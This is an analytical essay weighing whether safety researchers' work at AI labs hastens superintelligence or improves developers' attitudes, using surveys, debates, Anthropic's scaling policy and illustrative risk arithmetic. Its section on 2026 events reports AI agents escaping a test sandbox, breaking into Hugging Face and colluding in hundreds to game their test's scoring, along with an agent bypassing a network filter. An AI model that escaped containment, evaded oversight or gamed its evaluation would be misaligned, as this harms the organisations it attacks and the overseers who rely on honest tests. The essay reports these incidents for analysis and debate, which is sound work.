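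Technical contributions can also make the company that pays for them look more respectable. One reader compared AI safety staff to someone who takes a job at Shell to argue for renewable energy. Oil companies can point to their renewable projects and carbon capture research while they continue to open new fields, and an AI company might use its safety department's papers in the same way. The reader had no strong evidence about how often people change such companies from inside. Someone from outside the field said that when a developer voices concern about safety and then releases a product with the problem unsolved, it is tempting to conclude that the concern was insincere. In that case, the researcher has persuaded people inside the company to listen but has made outsiders less likely to believe the company's warnings.

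### Refusing to take part

People who turn down well-paid work because they think it's dangerous give others a reason to believe them. Warnings are easy to make, and somebody who warns about AI while building it may have commercial motives. Byrnes noted that it can look hypocritical to build AGI on weekdays and spend weekends asking everyone to stop. Similarly, a participant in another discussion said that climate activists who don't fly, drive or eat meat leave their opponents with less to use against them.

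Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote about this, worried that refusing to contribute to AI capabilities would damage the culture of AI safety. He gave the example of people who hesitate to pay for ChatGPT because they feel they are contributing to the problem. Their subscriptions make almost no difference to OpenAI's finances, so he cared more about what such a boycott signals and whom it attracts. He asked whether hacker culture could have developed among people who were boycotting computers. He thought people do their best research when the problems excite them, and that a movement based on abstention could drive away people who feel that excitement.

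Ngo also feared that people who think alignment is impossibly hard would come to oppose the most productive alignment research. He compared them to environmentalists who reject nuclear power or carbon capture because these might make people feel better without solving the real problem. He supported some forms of public advocacy and would have liked AI development to go more slowly, but he wanted advocates to consider their effect on the community's culture.

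One critic replied that Ngo's comparison could equally support the opposite conclusion. An enthusiastic technical community might make progress too slowly and attract more talent to capability research, while a protest movement might win new laws and huge research budgets, as environmentalists have. Another critic said that radical climate and animal activism tends to draw people towards the mainstream versions of those causes. Ngo conceded that environmentalists had succeeded in getting renewable energy funded, but thought alignment research was much harder to accelerate with money.

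Whether refusal works probably depends on the audience. The public may see it as integrity, while engineers who enjoy their work may take it as a judgement on them and stop listening. There is some evidence that argument can change behaviour among people who already worry about AI. Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who fear a machine that would destroy humanity should at least consider trying to stop it from being built. She had the impression that people moved towards her view when she argued with them in person. A later reviewer recalled that slowing AI became a much more common goal around the time the essay appeared. But these were mostly people in the safety community, and someone who runs an AI company has much more to lose by agreeing.

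### Impressive results and competition

A striking demonstration can frighten one laboratory and encourage another to race, or do both to the same company. In the earlier example, the company's leaders would delay a release if they thought the chance of catastrophe was above 5%. Suppose an impressive result raises their estimate from 4% to 10%, but also attracts competitors, so that a six-month delay would now cost $20 billion. The higher cost raises their threshold to 20%, so they are further from delaying the release even though their estimate of the risk has more than doubled.

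ChatGPT may have had this kind of effect, since it made many people think about advanced AI for the first time, but it also set off the race that worried Habryka. A developer could not have chosen the benefit to attitudes without the harm from competition, because both had the same cause. Demonstrations that give people a reason to worry but little to sell, such as a test in which a model sabotages its own evaluation, should do better.

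### What AI researchers believe

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the largest regular survey of AI researchers. According to the group's *FAQ* on its methods, Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis includes 1,580 of them.

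In the best-known question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. There was no consensus, and Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers put the probability at 1% or less.

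| Survey | Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median chance of extinction or similar | Mean chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | by 2059 | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | by 2047 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | by 2042 | 10% | 18.3% |

ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected machines to overtake people 12 years sooner, but their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe stayed the same. That estimate doubled in the following survey, when the expected date moved by only five years. If impressive results quickly made researchers more afraid, the estimate would probably have risen most when the expected date moved most.

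The pattern is suggestive at best. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% and then jump to 10% while opinion shifts gradually, and the mean did rise slowly throughout. Different people also answered each time. A commenter on the 2023 essay noted that only 162 people had answered the 2022 question, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports 1,321 for the 2023 version.

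Some researchers who worried about AI did not want to slow it down. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Of respondents, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Half had put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. Even if everyone who wanted a slower pace was in that half, about a third of the worried researchers did not want one (assuming that similar people answered both questions). Support for a much slower pace grew from 5% in 2023 to 9%, though, and 72% wanted more safety research, which requires less of them than a slowdown would.

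Extinction may also rarely be researchers' main concern. Portfolio cites a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

### Do researchers know the safety arguments?

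In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) studied trust and understanding by contacting 1,090 people and surveying 111 with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Respondents rated how well they knew several safety concepts and how much they agreed with nine statements.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% of respondents knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Yet 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", while 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. They may think researchers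 should take the danger seriously but activists exaggerate it.

Respondents who knew alignment concepts tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them. If so, explaining alignment research to capability researchers might change many minds.

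The data fit other explanations just as well. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers learn these terms at work. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A participant in the 2023 thread argued that many predictions of doom appeal only to people with a weak grasp of deep learning and neuroscience, and Field's results do not rule that out.

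Field tested one explanation directly by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short texts, then asking about the same statements again. One text was Russell's summary of the alignment problem, another was a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and another was a news story that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not enough to distinguish the change from chance, so the test provides no evidence that spending a few minutes reading a good argument changes experts' minds. However, only 87 respondents got far enough to take part, or about 22 for each text, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

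### From answers to conduct

Surveys record what people say when their answers have no consequences for them, not whether a researcher who reports a 10% risk then refuses a project or delays a release. Most respondents also cannot decide how fast a leading company moves. AI Impacts believes its sample under-represents staff at those companies because they publish less and less at the venues it recruits from. At most about 18 respondents to Field's survey worked in industry.

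Survey results also depend a good deal on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard discussion gave a median estimate of around 50% at the start. The question was based on one that had given 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The Harvard version was worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later, but much of the gap probably reflects who goes to such events.

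Public statements by company leaders have not been a reliable guide to conduct either. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and that companies kept racing to build more capable systems afterwards. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers, describes the companies as racing to automate AI research even though many people in the field consider this its most urgent risk. The signatories may still believe what they signed. In terms of the earlier formula, they may have a high p but expect to lose more by acting alone.

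### The order of events in 2026

In 2026, the public had a rare chance to see developers' beliefs and decisions change together. According to a Bloomberg analysis that Insider.gr published in Greek, people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. Models had shown some worrying behaviour, but AI's economic effects got most of the attention.

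In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and, without OpenAI's researchers knowing, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smartmania reports that METR and Redwood Research, investigating at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could game it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), Anadolu Agency reported that break-ins by Anthropic's models had happened in badly configured tests since April.

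OpenAI then stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also held back its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the beginning of the AGI era.

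Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In his post, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he added that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. Two days later the post had 24 million views.

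Others in the field then gave their own estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control "in the very near term". According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving gave about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Leading early RLHF work at OpenAI had not made Christiano or Irving complacent.

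More than 1,100 employees of AI companies also signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Signing takes less courage than resigning, but the number of signatures shows that the concern extended well beyond a few safety researchers who gave interviews.

Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment.

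Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed to his company's own decision to delay a model, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Irving, by contrast, criticised the other leaders. He told Reuters, according to Smartmania, that companies exaggerate how much slowing down is a coordination problem and could simply stop by themselves.

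Later that month OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

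### What moved people

The order of events suggests that visible failures were the main cause of OpenAI's pauses. The August pause came after the Hugging Face attack but before Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, so neither the resignation nor the essay can explain it. The September pause also followed a failure, though news agencies differed on which one. Both pauses covered kinds of work in which agents could cause similar failures.

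Greater capability contributed, since weaker agents could not have carried out the attack, but it does not seem to have been enough by itself. OpenAI released Astra between its two pauses, while its president was hinting that AGI had arrived. If the company had considered a more capable model reason enough to stop, it would probably have stopped then.

The pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders had changed their minds about extinction. A company whose agents break into another business has to think about lawsuits, regulators and customers, and a cautious bank would probably pause too after a failure like that. The pauses also may not have set OpenAI back much, since the first lasted two weeks and covered only part of the company's training. Amodei asked for much more in his essay, but he and Altman immediately committed only to letting in evaluators, which need not slow anything down.

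People also drew different conclusions from the same failures. Amodei called for an industry-wide change of pace, Zuckerberg doubted that it was necessary, and Irving thought a company could stop on its own. Each interpreted the summer's events based on what he already believed about the risk and his competitors.

Individual choices seem to have affected what people said more than what they believed. Coxon's resignation prompted colleagues to state their estimates publicly, but nothing suggests that they formed those estimates that week, and the AI Impacts survey had found widespread concern 21 months earlier. The resignation probably made them more willing to speak. Speaking up can still affect decisions, because an executive can dismiss one dissenter but has to consider who will build the next model if a thousand employees object.

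Choices researchers made years earlier also affected how people understood the attack. METR and Redwood could investigate it because people had spent their careers building organisations that test AI models. Hugging Face would have known about the break-in without METR and Redwood, but it would have been much harder to learn that hundreds of agents had cooperated or what they were after. This counts in favour of safety research that prepares people to learn from failures. It is a poor argument for capability research, even though better agents made the failure possible, because the same reasoning would let anyone who increases a danger take credit for the alarm it causes.

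It is unclear how much opinion in the wider research community changed over the summer. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping. When AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group in December 2024, 34% preferred a slower pace, but the question was different. With only 103 respondents, chance alone could shift the Cybernews result by nearly ten points either way.

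The main weakness in this evidence is that no study isolates the effect of one research choice on developers' attitudes. A good test would compare decisions at similar companies or teams, only some of which had seen a particular result or hired a particular group of safety researchers. Field randomised what people read, but not what research existed, and he measured opinions a few minutes later. The Palisade interviews describe people's reasons but don't show what they would have thought in another job. The events of 2026 came too close together to separate the effects of a resignation from those of an attack or a new model.

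Coxon's career shows how hard it would be, even for one person, to separate the effect of research on timelines from its effect on attitudes. His warning was persuasive largely because he had spent three years training models, but that work also helped build the kind of system he was warning about. Nobody knows whether his colleagues would have spoken up that September if he had never taken the job.

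## Putting the effects on one scale

A researcher considering a job like Coxon's has to weigh lost weeks against changes in what other people believe. One way to compare them is to convert both into percentage-point changes in the chance that the future goes well. Time converts at an illustrative rate of 0.92 points per year of delay, or about 0.018 per week, which assumes a 20% risk from AI that falls by 5% a year. The interval converts at the 2022 commenter's rate of 0.5–1% of the future per doubling, if 1% of the future counts as one point. The value of a change in developers' attitudes depends on the decisions it affects. If better decisions cut AI risk from 20% to 19.8%, they add 0.2 points.

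Christiano's upper estimate is that the whole ChatGPT release brought superintelligence four weeks closer, a loss of about 0.07 points. The change in attitudes is a gain nearly three times as large, which would make up for about 11 lost weeks.

This exchange rate depends little on how dangerous AI is. Suppose a change in attitudes removes a fraction f of AI risk, while each year of delay removes a fraction s. If other existential risks are small enough to ignore, the change is worth f/s years of delay. The size of the risk cancels out because a more dangerous technology makes both caution and time more valuable. If s is 5%, removing 1% of the risk is worth a fifth of a year, or about ten weeks. With other risks included, the same reduction is worth about 11 weeks whether AI risk is 20% or 50%, and 17 weeks if it is 5%.

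The speed of safety progress matters much more. The table keeps AI risk at 20% and other existential risk at 0.1% a year.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Cost of arriving four weeks sooner | Cost of arriving two months sooner | Delay worth as much as cutting AI risk to 19.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 points | 0.02 points | 87 weeks |
| 2% | 0.02 points | 0.05 points | 33 weeks |
| 5% | 0.07 points | 0.15 points | 11 weeks |
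| 10% | 0.15 points | 0.32 points | 5 weeks |

Someone who thinks safety research is making no progress should therefore care more about developers' attitudes than about timelines, unless they expect a slow safety project to finish just before superintelligence arrives.

For most researchers both effects are tiny. In the square-root model, an average person-year of capability research brings AGI 26 minutes closer. If superintelligence also comes 26 minutes sooner, that adds about 0.00005 percentage points of risk, or one chance in two million. Suppose that one decision, such as holding back a dangerous model for six months, would cut AI risk from 20% to 18%. A researcher makes up for the lost 26 minutes by raising the probability of that decision by 1 in 43,000. A researcher who lowers it by the same amount, perhaps by making a reckless company look responsible, does twice as much harm as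 the lost time alone. The commenter was right that effects on attitudes can easily be larger than effects on timing, but nobody knows whether a typical researcher's effects on attitudes are good or bad.

### Counting each month once

The project in the earlier example lets people understand AGI six months sooner but brings superintelligence two months closer. With a five-year interval, the project loses 0.15 points from the lost time and gains 0.05–0.09 from the earlier understanding, for a net loss of 0.06–0.11 points. If AI risk falls by 2% a year instead of 5%, the loss from the lost time is only about 0.05 points, and the two effects roughly balance.

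These sums can easily count the same benefit twice. A longer interval is valuable partly because it gives more time for safety work, and the value assigned to delay already includes that time. Suppose people know AGI's design and expect superintelligence in ten years. A project that brings superintelligence a month closer loses 0.08 points through the lost time. It also shortens the interval by a month, which is a loss of about 0.01 points at the commenter's rate. Both losses come from the same month, so the total is still 0.08 points.

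*Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness* distinguishes several reasons for wanting a technology to arrive later. Protective technologies might come first, development might be more gradual, or existing safety efforts might get further before the technology arrives. These reasons overlap in practice. If an extra year of safety research produces a detector for deceptive AI before anyone builds a deceptive system, the detector should count only once, either as a benefit of time or as a better order of development. A company's decision to wait can likewise count as a delay or as a cut in AI risk, but not both.

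A simple precaution is to give every month a single price according to when it falls. Let a be the value of a month before people understand AGI, and b the value of a month between then and superintelligence. The project above removes six months of the earlier kind and adds four of the later kind, so its effect is

4b − 6a.

The project does good if a later month is worth more than one and a half times as much as an earlier one. If the figure of 0.92 points a year applies to delays that move both dates equally, a is about 0.077 points. The commenter's rate then implies that a later month is worth only 15–30% more than an earlier one when the interval is five years long. Christiano's guess was much higher. He thought a day with very powerful AI systems was worth about two days in 2023. His later period doesn't begin exactly when people understand AGI, but if b were twice a, the project would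 gain 0.15 points instead of losing up to 0.11 at the commenter's rate. Neither had measured anything, so whether the project does good depends on which guess one accepts.

### How much sooner because of Anthropic

Individual projects are hard to assess because they have little visible effect. Anthropic is a better test because its founders were worried about AI risk, it competes at the frontier of capabilities, and it has openly tried to influence how other companies behave.

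In 2023 a commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by three to five months through its effects over the previous nine months. Hardly anyone else had released models as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so the commenter thought that without Anthropic, OpenAI would have felt little pressure and would have released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 later. Each new feature, such as the ability of Anthropic's model to take in about 100,000 word fragments at once, also forced a response. At the illustrative rate, shortening timelines by three to five months does 0.23–0.38 points of harm.

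The commenter was criticising a post that listed careful AI companies among the ways to reduce the risk. The post's author replied that releasing a product some months earlier is very different from bringing transformative AI (AI that changes the whole world) closer by the same amount. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, the author argued, research would have continued, and the leading companies already had enough money to work at almost full speed until GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and profitable.

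The disagreement was about why investors put in their money. If ChatGPT created as much excitement as the industry could absorb, and money and talent then took a fixed time to arrive, an earlier release brought them in earlier. If investment depends on what the best available system can do, ChatGPT's release date hardly mattered once GPT-4 was out. The author guessed that the truth was somewhere in between, and added that a later ChatGPT release would also have delayed policymakers' attention.

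The commenter thought the full number of months was a lower limit, because earlier products bring in more talent and chips, and AI speeds up further AI research. The author replied that the releases and demonstrations that attract money would almost certainly have happened before transformative AI anyway. If they all happen three months earlier, transformative AI shouldn't arrive more than three months earlier.

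Earlier estimates for ChatGPT also suggest that three to five months is too high. If Anthropic only hurried the release along, it should have had a smaller effect than the release itself, which even Habryka put at 8–16 weeks. On Christiano's figures, the loss from this early influence was less than 0.07 points. That estimate excludes Anthropic's later influence. If competition from Anthropic since its founding has brought superintelligence six months closer, the loss is 0.46 points.

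One participant in another discussion thought the world would be worse off if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had never existed, because none of the leading companies would care about AI risk and a larger hardware overhang would have made progress faster once developers did scale up language models. A critic pointed out that the race after ChatGPT had also increased investment in chips. The participant accepted this but still thought a slower takeoff mattered more than a later date, which assumes that b is much larger than a.

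### Anthropic's influence on other companies

Anthropic's best claim to have changed attitudes is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish this kind of safety framework, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, and lawmakers have used them as a basis for regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company hoped the policy would require its own staff to treat important safeguards as requirements for training and releasing models, and would lead other companies to copy it in a "race to the top".

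The commenter who blamed Anthropic for the lost months expected the opposite influence, because a company that needs investors and talented staff cannot call too loudly for a slowdown and will probably resist any rule that would slow it down much. The commenter also complained that AI companies wanted regulators to wait until tests showed a danger, while most industries must first show that their products are safe. The post's author thought the effect on regulation was far from obvious, because a rule that binds all competitors need not hurt any one of them, and large firms have often supported rules that slowed their own industry.

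In February 2026, Anthropic weakened the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the new policy, if responsible developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

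*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change that has the same title as the company's announcement, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It concedes that people could easily have thought the commitments were binding. Anthropic has since revised the policy three more times, most recently in May 2026.

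GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments nobody would follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adequately replacing them.

Anthropic argues against pausing alone on the grounds that its rivals are close enough to carry on at the same speed without it. If so, Anthropic can't be bringing superintelligence much closer. A defender of the company can therefore consistently say that it does little harm by continuing and would achieve little by stopping. But a critic who thinks it has brought superintelligence five months closer should expect a pause to achieve a good deal by winning back some of that time.

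Anthropic's influence on safety may also have been replaceable. If another company would have published a similar framework a year later, Anthropic deserves credit only for what such frameworks achieved by arriving a year earlier.

### What decides the verdict on Anthropic

The table gives the reduction in AI risk that Anthropic's influence must have achieved to make up for different amounts of lost time.

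| How much sooner superintelligence arrives | Cost | AI risk must fall from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.02 points | 19.98% |
| 4 weeks | 0.07 points | 19.93% |
| 3 months | 0.23 points | 19.77% |
| 5 months | 0.38 points | 19.62% |
| 1 year | 0.92 points | 19.08% |

Suppose that all the companies' safety frameworks together cut AI risk by one percentage point, that Anthropic deserves half the credit, and that half of the benefit remains after the 2026 revision. Anthropic's influence then cuts risk by 0.25 points, enough to offset AI arriving about 14 weeks sooner. If only a tenth of the benefit remains, it offsets less than three weeks. If the frameworks cut risk by three points and half of that remains, Anthropic's share is 0.75 points, which offsets almost ten months.

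The most important unknown is how much such policies change what companies do when a safeguard becomes expensive. Better estimates of the lost time would help less, because losing even a whole year raises AI risk by less than one point at the illustrative rate. The frameworks, by contrast, might have cut AI risk by several points, had no effect, or even raised it by reassuring people who would otherwise have demanded stricter rules.

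There isn't much evidence on this yet. Eleven companies published similar frameworks, which shows that Anthropic influenced what they wrote, or at least was early. Altman's promise to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators also fits a race to the top, but neither company has to slow down to keep its word. The pledge to stop training could have been very expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it while competitors were advancing quickly. That suggests the policies have less effect when they cost more, which is when they would reduce the risk most.

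### Whether guessed numbers are worth having

All these sums rest on guesses, so the second decimal place means nothing, but they can still expose mistakes. Shah told Conjecture that writing down equations and putting in actual numbers would have made it much more obvious that its model of compounding progress was unreasonable. Conjecture answered that more equations would not be a good use of its time, because nobody understands AI progress well enough to model it properly. But simple arithmetic was enough to show that the "small" boost in Conjecture's graph was not small.

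The commenter who wanted numbers from Soares also thought they could help him appeal to researchers who don't share his outlook. Those researchers have no reason to stop their work just because it looks harmful to Soares. He could try to convert them to his entire view of AI, which is a lot to ask. Or he could tell them how much harm he thinks they are doing, so that they can judge whether it is worth changing their plans for his sake. A rough figure is enough for that, as long as it distinguishes a very large harm from a negligible one.

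Inputs can also go out of date within a year or two. The author who defended careful AI companies in 2023 had been considerably more negative about them in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, when adding a competitor seemed likely to speed up the race more. Another participant argued in 2023 that DeepMind was much more dangerous than OpenAI or Anthropic because it relied on reinforcement learning, which was more likely to produce systems with their own goals. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the training that OpenAI then paused was reinforcement learning.

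False confidence in one input can reverse a result. Suppose a risky project gains 0.3 points if AGI is less than five years away and loses 0.2 points otherwise. Someone certain that AGI is that close would expect the project to gain 0.3 points, but someone who gives it a 30% chance should expect a loss of 0.05. One commenter was extremely worried about gambles like this, which tend to look good only to people who treat their best guess about timelines as a fact.

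The 2023 critic of Anthropic distrusted any argument that others would have done the same harmful thing anyway. The critic thought such arguments rest on too much certainty about what would have happened and leave out indirect effects, such as an extra competitor convincing investors that competing is possible. That is a fair reason to be wary of the low estimates, but it doesn't justify a high one, since the indirect benefits of a safety policy are just as hard to trace.

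### Who does the sums

People's estimates also tend to favour what they already wanted to do. Conjecture thought this bias mainly favoured capability research, because it brings money and status and because the world puts far more effort into arguing for advancing AI than for caution. The commenter who sided with Conjecture admitted being strongly tempted by wishful thinking about the danger.

Shah didn't recognise these pressures from his own jobs, at an academic AI safety centre and on DeepMind's alignment team. He felt social pressure to work on safety instead of capabilities, and he wanted to do something important. He guessed that other alignment researchers felt uncomfortable about contributing to a problem that could end humanity, or preferred mathematical puzzles to engineering. Pressures like the ones he described would make someone overestimate the harm of capability research.

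In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett describes a similar bias across a community. He disagrees with most effective altruists about whether to slow AI down, and thinks doing so has become a "sacred" value for many of them, even though the case for it depends on uncertain empirical claims. If he is right, members who calculate that a capability project does good may keep the result to themselves, and published estimates will show more agreement than private ones.

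Bias can do more damage than ordinary error. Imagine 100 proposed projects, of which 60 would each raise the chance of a good future by 0.01 points and 40 would each lower it by 0.02. Carrying out all of them would lower the chance by 0.2 points, so a ban is better than no restraint. If researchers are equally likely to misjudge good and bad projects, deciding case by case is better than a ban as long as they are right more than 57% of the time. But if they are judging their own work and approve 95% of the good projects and 80% of the bad ones, they judge 65 of the 100 projects correctly and still lower the chance by 0.07 points.

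### When a shared norm does better

One reader of Soares's post thought that if people who worry about AI can't agree on a norm against advancing capabilities, they can hardly collaborate on anything. There is a good argument for such a norm even if everyone is honest and careful. Suppose any of 20 people could carry out a harmful project alone, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This is known as the unilateralist's curse, because whoever is most optimistic makes the decision.

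The curse can be reduced without a total ban. If the 20 people agreed to follow the majority vote of five equally reliable judges, the harmful project would go ahead less than 1% of the time, while most of the good projects still would. Real judges would do worse because they would read the same essays and make some of the same mistakes. But judges with no stake in a project would at least avoid the bias of researchers who approve their own work.

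Another compromise is to set a demanding threshold. The commenter who took Conjecture's side wanted to examine proposals for closing overhangs more strictly than other research. Shah disliked arguments about burdens of proof, and he was right that a strict standard can't replace an estimate. But a strict standard makes sense for researchers assessing their own projects, who could require the benefit to be, say, twice the harm to allow for their bias.

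### Bargaining between worldviews

Norms work poorly among people who disagree about the facts. As an alternative, the 2022 commenter suggested that Soares might care enough about stopping this research to trade for it in some "grand inter-worldview bargaining", in which people with different views of AI each give up something that matters more to the other side.

They have plenty of room to trade if their estimates differ enough. Suppose a theorist puts AI risk at 50%, falling by 10% a year, while an engineer puts it at 5%, falling by 5% a year. A week's delay reduces the risk by 0.095 percentage points on the theorist's estimate, but by only 0.003 on the engineer's. The engineer could give up a project that brings superintelligence a week closer, losing little by her own estimate, and ask in return for something she values, such as the theorist's help in testing her company's models.

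The theorist's figures support the commenter's guess that Soares would gain more from one new recruit than from one person giving up ordinary capability research. An average year of such research raises AI risk by about 0.00025 points. If 100 theorists produce half of the yearly fall in risk, with square-root returns, one more theorist lowers the risk by about 0.0125 points a year, or 50 times as much. The theorist should therefore ask the engineer's side for one recruit before asking 50 average researchers to stop. But stopping a project that would bring superintelligence a whole week closer is worth nearly eight recruits.

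Something like this trade already exists informally. The participant who defended early language models thought that theoretical work unconnected to today's systems was doomed, but supported funding it in case that judgement was wrong. In return, theorists were supposed to tolerate it when people worried about AI risk worked at leading companies, including on capabilities. The participant regarded hostile rhetoric about those companies as breaking a truce. Their opponent thought neither approach could work, so they had little reason to want a truce.

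A bargain would be hard to enforce even between willing parties. If a researcher accepts something in exchange for dropping a project, nobody can check whether they would have carried it out, and generous offers would encourage others to threaten harmful work. Competing companies can more easily see whether a rival has released a model. Anthropic's original pledge to pause required nothing of its competitors, so it gave them no reason to pause. An agreement in which several companies pause only if the others do would give them a reason, and would be less expensive to keep.
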